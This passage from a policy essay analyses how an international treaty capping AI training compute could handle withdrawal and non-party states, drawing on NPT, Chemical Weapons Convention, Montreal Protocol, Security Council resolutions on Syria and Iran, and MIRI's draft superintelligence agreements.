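Ukraine was at war, so the convention's rule on armed conflict prevented it from completing a withdrawal. In July 2025, Ukraine announced that it was suspending the convention's operation instead. Several parties objected that the convention does not allow suspension. The strict exit rule kept Ukraine formally a party but did not secure its compliance.

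These cases are ambiguous evidence for the value of an exit clause. Finland joined only in 2012 and then destroyed about a million mines, so the convention restrained it for more than a decade. We do not know whether Finland would have joined a treaty it could not leave. Its departure shows that a treaty can lose the members its limits burden most, even when the right to withdraw works as designed.

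### How much notice an AI treaty should require

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, applies this reasoning to a cap on the computing power used to train an AI model. He assumes that China and the members of NATO have joined and that some states with much less capability have not. The agreement would run for five years while a new organisation worked out conditions for relaxing the cap. A party could withdraw because of extraordinary events, with four months' notice.

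Finke derives the four-month withdrawal period from a scenario in which a non-party that was far behind acquires enough chips for a training run at the cap and starts building a data centre to house them. He wants the parties to be able to leave in time to stay ahead, so he chose a period that would release them by the time even the quickest builder had finished. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, and the fastest planned construction of a gigawatt-scale site takes twelve. Four months is shorter than usual, at the 28th percentile of the 86 agreements that Koremenos and Nau analysed.

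The same build times apply to a departing party, which could give notice and start building on the same day. A cap on training does not forbid construction, so the party could lawfully build during the notice period, but it could not lawfully train above the cap until the period ended. The other parties are also bound until they have given notice and waited. If they wait to see whether the party leaves, and give notice only on the day it does, they remain bound for another full notice period after it has left.

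| Notice period | Four-month site when the leaver's notice ends | Twelve-month site when the leaver's notice ends | Leaver's head start if the others give notice only then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | One month from completion | Nine months from completion | Two months with the four-month site; none with the other |
| 4 months | Just finished | Eight months from completion | Four months with the four-month site; none with the other |
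| 12 months | Finished eight months earlier | Just finished | Twelve months with either site |

The head start is the time during which the leaver has a working site and can lawfully exceed the cap while the other parties cannot. The others can avoid it by giving notice on the same day as the leaver, which would release everyone together. But then one state's notice could end the whole agreement within months, even if that state later changed its mind. The treaty could instead release the remaining parties automatically on the day a withdrawal takes effect, so they would not have to decide in advance whether to leave.

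A non-party, unlike a party that withdraws, owes no notice before training above the cap. Suppose it needs four months to build a site, and a party gives notice on the day construction starts. A notice period of three or four months would free that party by the time the site is ready. With a twelve-month period, the non-party could train above the cap for eight months before the party was free to do the same. For comparison, Finke puts the American lead over China at around seven months. Each month that the construction goes unnoticed delays the party's release by another month.

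Twelve months' notice gives the parties more time to bring a leaver back, and a 2025 draft agreement on superintelligence by Aaron Scher and colleagues also uses that period. But such long notice leaves the parties exposed to an outsider, and for the last eight months a leaver could have a finished data centre with only its promise and the inspectors to stop it from training above the cap. Four months suits Finke's scenario better, though it gives diplomats little time. Shorter notice went with fewer signatures in the environmental treaties, which is a weak reason to worry that four months would also put some states off.

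Finke notes that construction may become faster, which would shorten both build times, and that reliable monitoring of computing capacity would weaken the case for short notice by giving the parties earlier warning. His scenario also assumes that the rival still has to build data centres. A party that already had large ones, such as the United States or China, could start a training run above the cap on the day its withdrawal took effect. Notice would then mainly give the other parties time to negotiate and to prepare their own runs. A treaty that limited the construction of very large sites, or opened them to inspectors from the start, would provide earlier warning than the notice.

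### The state most likely to leave

The main objection to a right to withdraw is that the state most worth restraining is also the one most likely to leave. A government with little AI industry loses almost nothing by staying in, but one that believes it is about to gain a decisive lead has a strong reason to leave just when its departure would be most dangerous. In the nuclear case, the only state to announce its withdrawal from the NPT, North Korea, went on to test nuclear weapons.

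Defenders of consent can reply that a state that withdraws might never have joined a treaty without an exit. While it remains a party, it accepts the cap, admits inspectors and gives the others information they would otherwise lack. Its notice of withdrawal publicly signals that something has changed. A state with no lawful way out might stay and cheat, which would be harder to detect.

Leaving out a withdrawal clause does not reliably keep states in a treaty. Helfer reports that the Soviet Union and eight of its allies left the World Health Organization, and that Czechoslovakia, Hungary and Poland left UNESCO, the UN's cultural organisation, although neither body's founding treaty had such a clause. All of them later returned. UNESCO's members responded to the departures by adding a right to withdraw to its constitution, as the United States had suggested.

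Finke himself would omit the withdrawal clause if no capable state remained outside the agreement. He cites the relative success of the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited warships, and the disputes over withdrawals from later arms treaties. But the naval treaty is a weak precedent for omitting the clause, because any party could end it by giving two years' notice, effective at the end of 1936 or later, and Japan gave notice in 1934. Some capable states would probably also refuse to join an AI agreement they could not leave.

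A harder problem is that a state might use its membership to prepare for leaving. It could buy advanced chips as a party in good standing, then leave and use them to train above the cap. After North Korea left the NPT, the European Union proposed that nuclear equipment developed for peaceful purposes should remain under safeguards when a state withdraws, and Bunn and Timerbaev agreed. An AI treaty could similarly require that chips bought during membership remain subject to inspection or go back to the supplier. This would be consistent with consent, since every party would have accepted the rule on joining. But it would still depend on a state that had just left the treaty continuing to admit inspectors or shipping its chips abroad.

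The reply is also weak when a state objects to the limit itself rather than to being locked in. India, Pakistan and Israel could have joined the NPT knowing they could leave on three months' notice, but they would have had to give up nuclear weapons while they were members, and none of them joined.

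## The case for a treaty with the Council in reserve

Under the middle view, states would base an AI regime on a treaty with a right to withdraw and keep the Security Council in reserve. Most parties would never receive a Council order. The Council would act only if a state left the treaty in threatening circumstances, or if a non-party's training runs endangered others.

Under this arrangement, the states that have to admit inspectors would write the detailed rules, and the Council would only have to agree about one state's conduct at one time. But it would have to agree during a crisis, when a permanent member might be protecting that state. Supporters of the middle view have therefore tried to settle part of the Council's response in advance.

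### What Bunn and Rhinelander proposed

When North Korea announced in January 2003 that it was leaving the NPT, the Council took no action. In their May 2005 article *NPT Withdrawal*, Bunn and Rhinelander warned that this inaction would encourage other states to leave. They wanted that month's NPT review conference to ask the Council for a new resolution or statement on withdrawal, and cited resolution 1540 as a precedent.

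The Council would announce that it would examine every future withdrawal to see whether the state was leaving to make nuclear weapons. If it was, the Council would consider whether this threatened the peace and how to stop the state. Bunn and Rhinelander also adopted a German proposal to forbid withdrawal by a state that was breaking the treaty. They adopted another proposal, from a group of experts convened by Stanford and Princeton, to ban a withdrawing state from using fissile material, or the plants that make it, if it had acquired them while a party to the treaty.

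A notice of withdrawal would automatically trigger only the examination. The two prohibitions could apply without a further vote if the Council adopted them in binding language. The Council would have to vote on any sanctions or use of force, and a permanent member could veto either.

The plan's legal basis is the duty to notify the Council and give reasons, which the NPT's drafters added when they adapted the test ban treaty's withdrawal clause. Bunn and Rhinelander (2005), in *The Right to Withdraw from the NPT*, infer from this addition that the Council may delay or prevent a withdrawal that could threaten the peace. They quote Mohamed Shaker, an Egyptian diplomat who wrote a history of the negotiations. He thought the Council would also be a suitable place to address the withdrawing state's security fears. A state that left an AI treaty because a rival was overtaking it could take that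 complaint to the Council, though with little hope if the rival had a veto.

The law professor Joyner, in *What if Iran Withdraws from the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty?*, concludes instead from the clause's words "if it decides" that the withdrawing party alone judges its reasons, subject only to a duty of good faith. On his reading, other states and the Council may criticise the decision but cannot overrule it. When the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 under a very similar clause, President Bush gave general reasons about a changed world, and no state called them insufficient.

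Joyner's reading fits the words of the clause better, but it restricts the Council less than it seems to, because the Council's powers come from the Charter. As Bunn and Rhinelander note, those powers continue after the notice period ends. A reserve power for AI could therefore leave the right to withdraw intact and let the Council regulate what a state does after it withdraws.

Requiring a departing state to keep its imported chips under inspection would also do less damage to the case for consent, because it would be a smaller deterrent to joining than Germany's proposal. That proposal covered any state that "is or is alleged to be" in breach, so an accusation might have been enough to keep a state in the treaty. A government that valued the exit clause as insurance would have had much less reason to join.

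### Goldschmidt's standing resolution

Pierre Goldschmidt, who headed the IAEA's safeguards department from 1999 to 2005, wanted the Council to decide more in advance. In several papers written after he left the agency, he proposed a binding resolution under Chapter VII that would name no country and that the Council would adopt before any crisis. He accepted that states have a right to leave the NPT. His resolution would attach consequences to leaving after the IAEA had found the state in breach of its safeguards agreement:

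- The withdrawal would automatically count as a threat to the peace.
- The IAEA would seal the material and equipment that the state had obtained under its safeguards agreement.
- The state would have to let the agency supervise their removal from the country, and they would remain under safeguards.

Goldschmidt also wanted a procedure for states that broke their safeguards agreements without leaving the treaty. At the IAEA's request, the Council would adopt a resolution giving inspectors wider access than usual. If the state still did not cooperate, a second resolution would require it to suspend enrichment and reprocessing, the two processes that can produce material for a bomb.

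Governments might accept such a resolution more readily before a crisis, when adopting it would not single out any state and they do not yet know which state it will affect. A state considering leaving the treaty would also know the consequences beforehand. But permanent members can usually guess which of their partners it might affect, and the Council has never adopted Goldschmidt's resolution.

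Parts of his plan would also be less automatic than they sound. The finding of a threat and the duty to keep equipment under safeguards could take effect without another vote, because the Council would already have approved them. The resolutions on access and enrichment would each need a new vote, and a permanent member could veto one even after promising to support it. Inspectors could seal the equipment only if the state let them in or was forced to.

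Suppose the Council had adopted a similar resolution for the 150-state AI treaty. If a party gave notice of withdrawal after the inspectorate had found it in breach, its chips would remain under inspection and suppliers would have to stop deliveries on the day it left. A party that left without having been found in breach would avoid both consequences. The original holdout would avoid them too, because it has no membership to renounce and no inspectors to report a breach. To cover these two states, the resolution would need another trigger, such as a training run above the cap, and a body able to detect such a run from outside the country.

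### What the Council accepted in resolution 1887

The Council came closest to these proposals on 24 September 2009, when it unanimously adopted resolution 1887 at a summit chaired by President Barack Obama. In it, the Council "undertakes to address without delay" any notice of withdrawal from the NPT, including the reasons the state gives, and affirms that a state remains responsible for violations it committed before leaving. The Council also encourages states that export nuclear goods to require buyers to agree that the supplier can demand the goods back if the buyer leaves its safeguards agreement or is found in breach of it.

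Resolution 1887 gave Bunn and Rhinelander the automatic examination of withdrawals they had asked for. It did not forbid a state in breach to leave, or declare in advance, as Goldschmidt wanted, that any withdrawal would threaten the peace. France had proposed in 2004 that departing states should return what they had acquired as parties to the treaty, but the resolution only advised exporters to require this.

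The resolution imposes no new obligations on a state that withdraws. The Council did not invoke Chapter VII, and the verbs in these passages are "undertakes", "affirms" and "encourages". States were already responsible for earlier breaches under the law of treaties. The Council's undertaking concerns its own agenda, and the Council could fulfil it by holding a meeting at which the members disagreed.

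The NPT review conferences from 2005 to 2022 set no conditions for withdrawal. The 2005 conference ended without agreement on substance. In 2010 the parties adopted 64 follow-up actions, none of which set such conditions. The conference president issued a separate account of the debate on his own responsibility. It recorded that many states thought a party that withdrew remained answerable for its past violations, and that views differed on the other points. Disputes over a Middle Eastern zone free of weapons of mass destruction in 2015, and over the war in Ukraine in 2022, prevented the parties from adopting a final document.

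Some non-aligned states objected that new conditions on withdrawal would amount to rewriting Article X of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. An amendment would need the approval of a majority of the parties, including all five recognised nuclear powers and every other party then on the IAEA's board. Negotiators of an AI treaty could avoid this difficulty by including the consequences of withdrawal in the original text.

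### Syria joins under threat

Syria is the best example of a non-party accepting a treaty and a Council order together. In 2013 it was one of the few states outside the Chemical Weapons Convention. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) verifies compliance with the convention's ban.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 21 August 2013 | A sarin attack kills hundreds of people in Ghouta, near Damascus |
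| 31 August | President Obama says he has decided to strike Syria but will ask Congress first |
| 9 September | Russia proposes placing Syria's chemical weapons under international control |
| 14 September | Syria deposits its accession to the convention; the United States and Russia agree a plan for destroying the weapons |
| 27 September | The OPCW's Executive Council adopts a timetable, and the Security Council makes it compulsory in resolution 2118 |
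| 14 October | The convention enters into force for Syria |
| 23 June 2014 | The last of the declared chemicals leave the country |
| 4 January 2016 | The OPCW announces that the last of them have been destroyed |

In Resolution 2118, the Security Council decided that Syria must not use, make or keep chemical weapons and must comply with the OPCW's timetable. Russia would not accept a text under Chapter VII, but the resolution was still binding because it used the verb "decides" and Article 25 of the Charter obliges UN members to carry out the Council's decisions. It took effect 17 days before the Chemical Weapons Convention entered into force for Syria. The resolution has no withdrawal clause, so it would have continued to bind Syria even if Syria had left the convention, as any party can on 90 days' notice.

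Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, and other states destroyed most of them outside the country while the civil war continued. It is hard to say how much the Council contributed to this. By the time it voted, Syria had already applied to join the Chemical Weapons Convention, under the threat of American strikes and at the urging of Russia, its main ally. The resolution gave the agreement between Washington and Moscow legal force and a deadline.

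An accession obtained in this way could also be challenged legally, because a treaty procured by an unlawful threat of force is void. Syria never made that argument, but a government that joined an AI treaty under similar pressure might make it later, when it wanted to leave.

Syria's declaration was incomplete. In April 2017 sarin killed more than 80 people in Khan Shaykhun, and a joint investigation by the UN and the OPCW held the Syrian government responsible. OPCW investigators later attributed several other attacks to it, including a 2018 chlorine attack at Douma. After Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024, the new authorities gave inspectors access. The OPCW said in 2025 that more than 100 sites might have been connected with the programme, far more than Assad's government had declared. Nineteen questions about the original declaration were still open that year.

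The Council had said in resolution 2118 that it would impose measures under Chapter VII if Syria did not comply. In February 2017, Western members proposed sanctions for chemical attacks, but Russia and China vetoed them. That November, Russia vetoed an extension of the joint investigation. In 2021 the convention's parties suspended Syria's right to vote at the OPCW, which they could do without the Council.

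An AI inspectorate that relied on a new member's own list of its data centres would have the same difficulty with undeclared sites. The promise of later sanctions would help only if the permanent members still agreed to impose them when the inspectorate found an undeclared site.

### Iran and an order stricter than the treaty

Iran has been a party to the NPT since 1970. The treaty lets members enrich uranium for peaceful purposes under safeguards, although the same technology can produce weapons material. After evidence of undeclared nuclear work emerged in 2002, Iran agreed with France, Germany and Britain to suspend enrichment voluntarily. *UN Security Council's Waning Role in Addressing Nuclear Nonproliferation* (Mutalov, 2025) reports that Iran rejected the Europeans' final offer in August 2005 because it was vague about benefits and amounted to a permanent ban on making nuclear fuel.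 Iran then restarted part of its programme.

The IAEA's board reported Iran to the Council in early 2006. Resolution 1696, adopted that July, made the suspension of enrichment compulsory, and resolution 1737 in December added sanctions on nuclear and missile supplies. Further resolutions in 2007, 2008 and 2010 tightened the sanctions. All five permanent members voted for each of these measures, which required more of Iran than the NPT did.

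Iran argued that the Council was denying its rights under the treaty and kept enriching uranium. It had a few hundred centrifuges, the machines used for enrichment, in 2006 and about 19,000 by 2013. The permanent members had agreed on a valid order and broad sanctions, but Iran did not suspend enrichment. The sanctions probably helped bring Iran to negotiate, although American and European measures against its oil exports and banks went well beyond what the Council required.

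In July 2015 Iran accepted closer inspection and limits on uranium enrichment in return for relief from sanctions. Resolution 2231 endorsed the deal and provided for ending the earlier resolutions, which lapsed in January 2016. A limit that Iran had negotiated therefore replaced the demand that it stop enriching. Iran could enrich uranium to 3.67 per cent, which is enough for power reactors and far below weapons grade.

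Resolution 2231 also included an automatic trigger, known as "snapback". Any state in the deal could notify the Council that another was seriously failing to meet its commitments. The old sanctions resolutions would then return after thirty days unless the Council voted to keep them terminated. Any permanent member could veto that vote, so Russia and China could not use their vetoes to protect Iran from the return of sanctions. The mechanism was due to expire on 18 October 2025.

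### How snapback worked in 2025

The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran began exceeding its limits the following year. Washington tried to trigger snapback in 2020, but most Council members held that it had lost the right by leaving. On 12 June 2025, the IAEA's board found Iran in non-compliance with its obligations, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UNSC*. Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and the United States joined the strikes later that month.

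France, Germany and Britain triggered snapback on 28 August 2025. Four Council members voted on 19 September for a resolution to keep the old sanctions terminated, and four voted a week later for a Russian and Chinese draft that would have delayed their return by six months. The old resolutions, including the order that Iran stop enriching uranium, came back into force on 27 September, New York time.

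Russia and China rejected this, arguing that the Europeans had failed to follow the deal's procedures, so snapback had no legal effect and resolution 2231 expired as planned in October. France maintains that the old resolutions are in force again and that the UN Secretary-General has acknowledged this, as reported in Anadolu's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session*. Most Council members sided with the Europeans in the September 2025 votes, but no court has ruled on the question.

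A trigger prepared ten years earlier had restored the Security Council's sanctions on Iran without a new vote in favour, but carrying them out still required the Council's cooperation. *UN sanctions committee paralyzed as nuclear watchdog refers Iran to Security Council* (Kossaify, 2026) reports that on 10 September 2026 China and Russia again rejected the legitimacy of the committee meant to oversee the sanctions, which prevented it from working. A week later the United States proposed renewing the mandate of the committee's expert panel. Eleven Council members voted in favour and two abstained, but Russia and China vetoed the draft.

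When the General Assembly discussed that veto, China's delegate blamed the impasse on the American withdrawal from the deal and on two rounds of strikes against Iran during negotiations, according to Global Issues' *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this time on Iran* (2026). This is a serious political objection, whatever the merits of the procedural argument, because a state that has left an agreement, or attacked the country it covers, will have trouble persuading others to enforce it.

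The designers of an AI trigger could avoid part of this problem by writing a standing resolution that leaves monitoring to the treaty's own inspectorate, whose budget and staff would not depend on the Council. Snapback instead revived a panel whose mandate needed regular renewal, which Russia and China could veto. Even with a separate inspectorate, the resolution could not make a permanent member stop its companies from selling chips to the state under sanctions.

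### Iran's threats to leave

By late 2026 the Council was discussing Iran again but had taken no new action. The IAEA had been unable to inspect the bombed sites since June 2025, and more strikes on nuclear facilities followed in a war that began on 28 February 2026. On 9 September the agency's board voted 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the Council. Russia, China and Niger voted against. Iran's ambassador said that safe access to the damaged sites was "materially impossible", according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026).

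The Council met on 27 October, although Russia disputed the meeting's legality. The IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, asked Iran for immediate access. Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026), an Agence France-Presse report, described the referral as largely symbolic because China and Russia could veto any new sanctions.

Iranian politicians were threatening to leave the NPT. In September, lawmakers submitted a withdrawal bill to parliament's presiding board, according to state broadcaster Press TV's *Iranian lawmakers push for NPT withdrawal, submit bill to Parliament's Presiding Board* (2026). In November, members of the Assembly of Experts, the clerical body that chooses Iran's supreme leader, also called for Iran to reconsider its membership. On 23 November Ebrahim Azizi, who chairs parliament's national security committee, said that parliament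 could pass the law quickly once the country's leadership decided to leave, according to *Fars* (2026) in the Russian parliament's newspaper, Парламентская газета. Iran was still a party to the treaty.

Such threats are not new. Joyner quotes a former Iranian deputy foreign minister who wrote, when the earlier sanctions were in force, that Iran would have to reconsider its membership if the West kept denying its right to enrich. The Council can make membership less attractive to a party by ordering it to do more than the treaty requires. The attacks of 2025 and 2026 probably did more than the Council's orders to strengthen the case within Iran for leaving, since they began while Iran was a party under safeguards.

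If Iran gave notice of withdrawal, it would remain bound by the NPT for three months, and resolution 1887 commits the Council to take up the matter without delay. Joyner argues that withdrawal would remove the main legal basis for calling Iran's programme unlawful. That would be true only if snapback had failed to restore the Council's old resolutions, which forbid Iran to enrich whether or not it belongs to the NPT. Russia and China would say that those resolutions are not in force, and they could veto a new one.

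### How quickly the Council can act

The Council adopted resolution 2118 on Syria 37 days after the Ghouta attack. Its first binding order to Iran came almost four years after the first public evidence of undeclared sites, partly because the Europeans were negotiating. More recently, the board took almost fifteen months to report its June 2025 finding to the Council. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre took about four months, by Finke's account. If the Council moved as quickly as it did on Syria, it could act before a holdout finished a new site, but if it took as long as it did with Iran, the holdout could have trained several models above the cap by then.

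The speed in 2013 came from an agreement that the United States and Russia reached while Russia, Syria's main ally, could still offer Syria a way to avoid an attack. Neither permanent member had to give up anything of its own. Parties to an AI treaty could hope for similar speed against a small state if neither the United States nor China wanted that state to train very large models. They would have less reason to expect it if the state used chips or data centres supplied by either country.

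A standing resolution would save time only if the permanent members adopted it while they still agreed, and only for the consequences it specified. The best time to seek one would probably be while the AI treaty is being negotiated, when the United States and China would each want assurance that third states could not undercut the cap. But either could insist on exempting itself, or refuse a text whose consequences might apply to its own withdrawal.

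## The case for pressing non-parties without binding them

The parties to an AI treaty might not need to bind a holdout, a state that refuses to join, if they controlled something it could not do without. They could refuse to sell it advanced chips and keep its AI services out of their markets until it joined. Such trade bans, supply controls and other pressure are called non-party measures. The parties only promise one another how they will treat the holdout, so these measures give it no new obligations and require neither its consent nor a vote in the Security Council.

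Suppose the 150 states include the countries whose companies design and make nearly all advanced chips. Their treaty could forbid parties from supplying chips to non-parties. The holdout could still lawfully train models above the cap, but only with chips it already owned, made itself or smuggled in.

### Trade bans in two earlier treaties

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, such as the CFCs once common in refrigerators and aerosol cans. Its negotiators feared factories would move to countries that stayed outside the treaty. Article 4 therefore required parties to ban imports of the controlled chemicals from non-parties from 1990 and, as amended, exports to them from 1993. In 1993 parties also stopped importing listed products that contained the chemicals, including refrigerators and car air conditioners, from non-parties. They considered extending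 the import ban to goods made with the chemicals but not containing them, such as electronics, but decided this was not feasible.

A non-party could avoid these trade bans without joining if a meeting of the parties found that it fully complied with the protocol's limits and it had submitted data to show this. An AI treaty could make the same exception for a state that refused to sign but stayed below the cap and admitted inspectors.

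The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, sorts chemicals into three schedules. Parties may not send Schedule 1 chemicals, such as sarin, to a non-party. Since April 2000 the same ban has covered Schedule 2, which includes thiodiglycol, a chemical used to make both mustard gas and some inks. Schedule 3 contains chemicals that industry uses in bulk, such as phosgene. A non-party can still buy these if its government certifies that it will use them for permitted purposes and will not pass them on. The negotiators were less willing to prohibit trade where a ban would disrupt more ordinary commerce, and AI chips have many ordinary uses.

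### How much the bans achieved

The Montreal Protocol could take effect only when its members accounted for at least two-thirds of world consumption of the controlled chemicals, so outsiders stood to lose a large market from the start. Twenty-four states and the European Economic Community signed it in September 1987. By September 2009, every UN member had joined.

The economist Scott Barrett, in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003), gives the trade restrictions much of the credit. He argues that the threat was credible because parties gained from imposing a ban, which stopped production from moving abroad. Duncan Brack's *International Trade and the Montreal Protocol* (1996) cites South Korea, which exported manufactured goods and joined in 1992, when its access to the parties' markets was at stake.

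Money also mattered. China and India stayed out until the parties agreed in 1990 to create a fund to cover developing countries' compliance costs. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Developing countries also had ten extra years to meet the first limits, and chemical companies were bringing substitutes to market. These changes all came within a few years of the trade bans, so it is hard to say how many states the bans alone would have brought in. The bans probably did more to make staying out unattractive than to persuade governments that the limits were worthwhile.

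The Chemical Weapons Convention has 193 parties. Its limits on trade with non-parties worried even the United States, where the chemical industry's main association warned that staying out could cost up to $600 million a year in sales. The Senate approved ratification five days before the convention took effect. But Egypt and North Korea have never joined, and Israel signed in 1993 but has not ratified. These governments have evidently cared more about their security than about the lost trade in chemicals. A state that expected a decisive military advantage from a larger model would probably make the same calculation about an AI agreement.

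Broader research offers only indirect support. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) cites a review by Steven Hoffman and colleagues, which found that treaties have worked better when they concern trade or finance and contain enforcement mechanisms. That finding is mostly about how treaties affect their own members and does not isolate the effect of trade bans on outsiders.

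### Two drafts from MIRI

The most developed use of non-party measures for AI comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US non-profit. MIRI holds that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at every mental task, would probably kill everyone if built with present methods. Two drafts from the institute and its leaders would prohibit the development of superintelligence worldwide. The first, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The second, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), is a revised agreement published that November.

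The November agreement bans training runs above 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps a chip performs. That limit is slightly below what developers used for some leading models of 2025. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors. Parties must also move any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, into declared and monitored sites.

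The two drafts treat outsiders almost identically but distribute power among the members very differently:

| | Annotated treaty | November 2025 agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Body of all parties | Meets at least once a year, with one vote each | Review conference every three years |
| Executive council | 15 members: the Security Council's five permanent members and ten elected states | The United States and China at first; others may be added |
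| Council decisions | Mostly by majority | By consensus |
| Amendments | Any party can block one | Take effect when the executive council agrees |
| Regular budget | All parties pay | Executive council members pay |

Under the annotated treaty, the United States and China could both be outvoted on an inspection of their own sites, so either would find the treaty hard to accept. The November agreement solves that problem but disadvantages other states, because any that joined would be accepting in advance whatever amendments the United States and China later agreed on. UN members similarly promise to obey the Security Council, but the ordinary members at least vote to fill ten of its fifteen seats.

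Neither draft gives the Security Council a role in governing the regime. Appealing to it is listed, along with sanctions and visa bans, among the steps parties should normally try before using force. Scher and colleagues add in their commentary that their executive council could bring its recommendations to the Security Council and the General Assembly.

### Denying chips to outsiders

Both drafts reserve large-scale AI hardware for parties. A request to sell AI chips or chip-making equipment to a non-party would face a presumption of denial, and sales of other advanced chips to non-parties would need authorisation. Parties could generally buy chips from one another. Under the November agreement, however, the executive council would have to consent to a sale of chip-making equipment to a party, after considering the risk that the buyer would later leave the agreement.

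The drafters rely on how few companies make advanced chips and the equipment and memory they require. The Dutch firm ASML makes all the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines used for the most advanced chips, and the Taiwanese firm TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors. Two or three companies dominate high-bandwidth memory. MIRI argues that if China, the United States and their close allies all took part, no outsider could realistically make leading AI chips, and existing stocks would wear out or become obsolete. China is building its own supply chain, so the argument depends on China joining the agreement.

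Taiwan complicates the plan because it makes most of the world's AI chips but might be unable to join as a state. Scher and colleagues suggest copying Taiwan's nuclear arrangements. It is outside the NPT but accepts IAEA inspections under an agreement with the agency and the United States. An AI treaty would need a similar exception, or its supply rules would cut members off from their main supplier.

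MIRI would add rewards for joining, including access to the coalition's computing clusters and help with poorer countries' costs. Non-parties would face import bans on their AI services and, if necessary, wider sanctions. They could still rent monitored chips in party states over the internet, although MIRI says parties could withdraw this access too. Parties would also bar their own citizens and companies from assisting banned research anywhere, so a researcher who moved to a non-party state to continue such work would risk arrest.

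Chip denial would restrain very large training runs much better than runs just above the cap. Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 H100s would need about two years to perform 10²⁴ FLOP. If performance grew in proportion to cluster size, 1,600 H100s would need about a week, and about twenty years for a run a thousand times larger. Those 1,600 chips would have cost about $50 million at 2025 prices. The drafters think that intelligence agencies could probably find a site with 10,000 chips, but they are unsure whether agencies could find one with 1,000. A holdout that already had a modest stock of chips could therefore cross the cap before anyone noticed.

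Better algorithms would weaken chip denial further. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of capability falls to a third each year. At that rate, in a little over four years, results that now take 10²⁴ FLOP would take 10²², which 16 H100s can perform in about a week. An analysis MIRI published in December 2025 suggests that developers who are catching up may improve their algorithmic efficiency 60-fold a year, which would shorten the four years to little more than one. Progress would probably be slower in a country with few chips and no help from foreign researchers. Still, chip denial can delay the holdout but cannot keep it below a fixed level of capability indefinitely.

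A ban on supplying non-parties also lasts only as long as the suppliers want it to. In 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group made an exception for India, although India had never joined the NPT.

### Leaving under the two drafts

Both drafts copy the NPT's wording on extraordinary events and supreme interests but require twelve months' notice. During that year, the departing state must either ship its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment to a destination abroad that the regime approves or make them permanently unusable. Inspectors must certify that the state could not develop dangerous AI after leaving.

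This duty would be legally sound because the state would still be a party during the notice period. It would also close the loophole that lets a member stockpile chips and then leave with them. But while a state with one small data centre could comply in weeks, the United States would have to dismantle most of its AI industry to use its right to leave. The exit clause would then offer little protection to the states whose membership mattered most.

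A government determined to leave and build superintelligence would want to keep its chips, so under the drafts a former party remains exposed to "protective actions", which may include military force. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that sanctions did not stop North Korea's nuclear programme after it left the NPT. They also mention stronger precautions that they left out, such as remote switches that would let the United States and China permanently disable each other's clusters.

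### A treaty that says little about outsiders

The Conditional AI Safety Treaty, proposed by the Existential Risk Observatory, another non-profit, is much milder. In the version by Scholefield and colleagues, parties would require audits of models above a computing threshold and pause any whose risks public safety institutes judged unacceptable. This version recommends no measures against non-parties. The treaty would need the United States and China to join to be effective, and the proposal identifies trade and sharing AI's benefits as the most promising ways to attract other states.

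The same paper describes a scheme by Robert Trager and colleagues that is closer to the Montreal Protocol. An international organisation would certify only states that both enforced its safety standards and restricted trade in AI products with uncertified states. This would put pressure on any government whose companies sold AI abroad, but less on a state that wanted a powerful model for its own army.

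In *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty*, the Observatory admits that getting China and other countries to accept and enforce its treaty would be a "major geopolitical challenge". If one of them refused, the treaty would provide no agreed response, whereas MIRI's drafts would permit an attack.

### What protective actions would allow

Under both drafts, a single party could take protective action if it had credible evidence that any state, inside or outside the treaty, was developing superintelligence or was about to try. The action could be cyber sabotage, the seizure of chips or a military strike on a data centre. It would have to be necessary, proportionate and normally a last resort, and the party taking it would have to publish its reasons and the conditions for stopping. That party could not seize territory or try to change the other state's government. The other parties would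 promise not to retaliate and not to treat the action as aggression.

The trigger is broad because both drafts presume that any unauthorised development beyond their training limits is aimed at superintelligence. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in 2024, was trained with about three times the compute that the November agreement allows. A non-party that repeated that training run would, on paper, give every party grounds to act against it.

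No party needs permission before acting, but the executive council reviews the action afterwards. Under the annotated treaty, a majority of the council's fifteen members could rule against an attacker. The council under the November agreement acts by consensus, so it could not condemn an American strike without American agreement, or a Chinese one without China's.

### Whether the parties can authorise force

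Scher and colleagues, who drafted the annotated treaty, say they are "not well-versed in international law", and this matters most for protective action. They cite Security Council resolution 1718, which imposed sanctions on North Korea in 2006, as a precedent for acting against a state that has withdrawn. The Council acted under its Chapter VII powers, which do not come from the NPT's parties. The resolution therefore shows that the Council can act against a former party, but it does not settle whether a treaty's remaining members could do so on their own.

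Article 2(4) of the Charter forbids states to threaten or use force against one another. The recognised exceptions are Council authorisation and self-defence, and a state may also consent to foreign forces on its territory. A holdout has given no consent, and other states cannot give it on the holdout's behalf by signing a treaty. Nor can their treaty override the Charter. Most lawyers also regard the core of the ban on force as a peremptory norm, a rule so basic that any treaty conflicting with it is void. Article 53 requires even regional organisations to obtain the Council's authorisation for enforcement action.

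So the promise not to treat a strike as aggression would bind only the states that made it. The holdout could call the strike an armed attack, defend itself and ask its allies for help. A former party would be in a slightly weaker position, since it once accepted a clause that exposed it to a strike after leaving. But it is very doubtful that a state can irrevocably consent to a future attack on itself.

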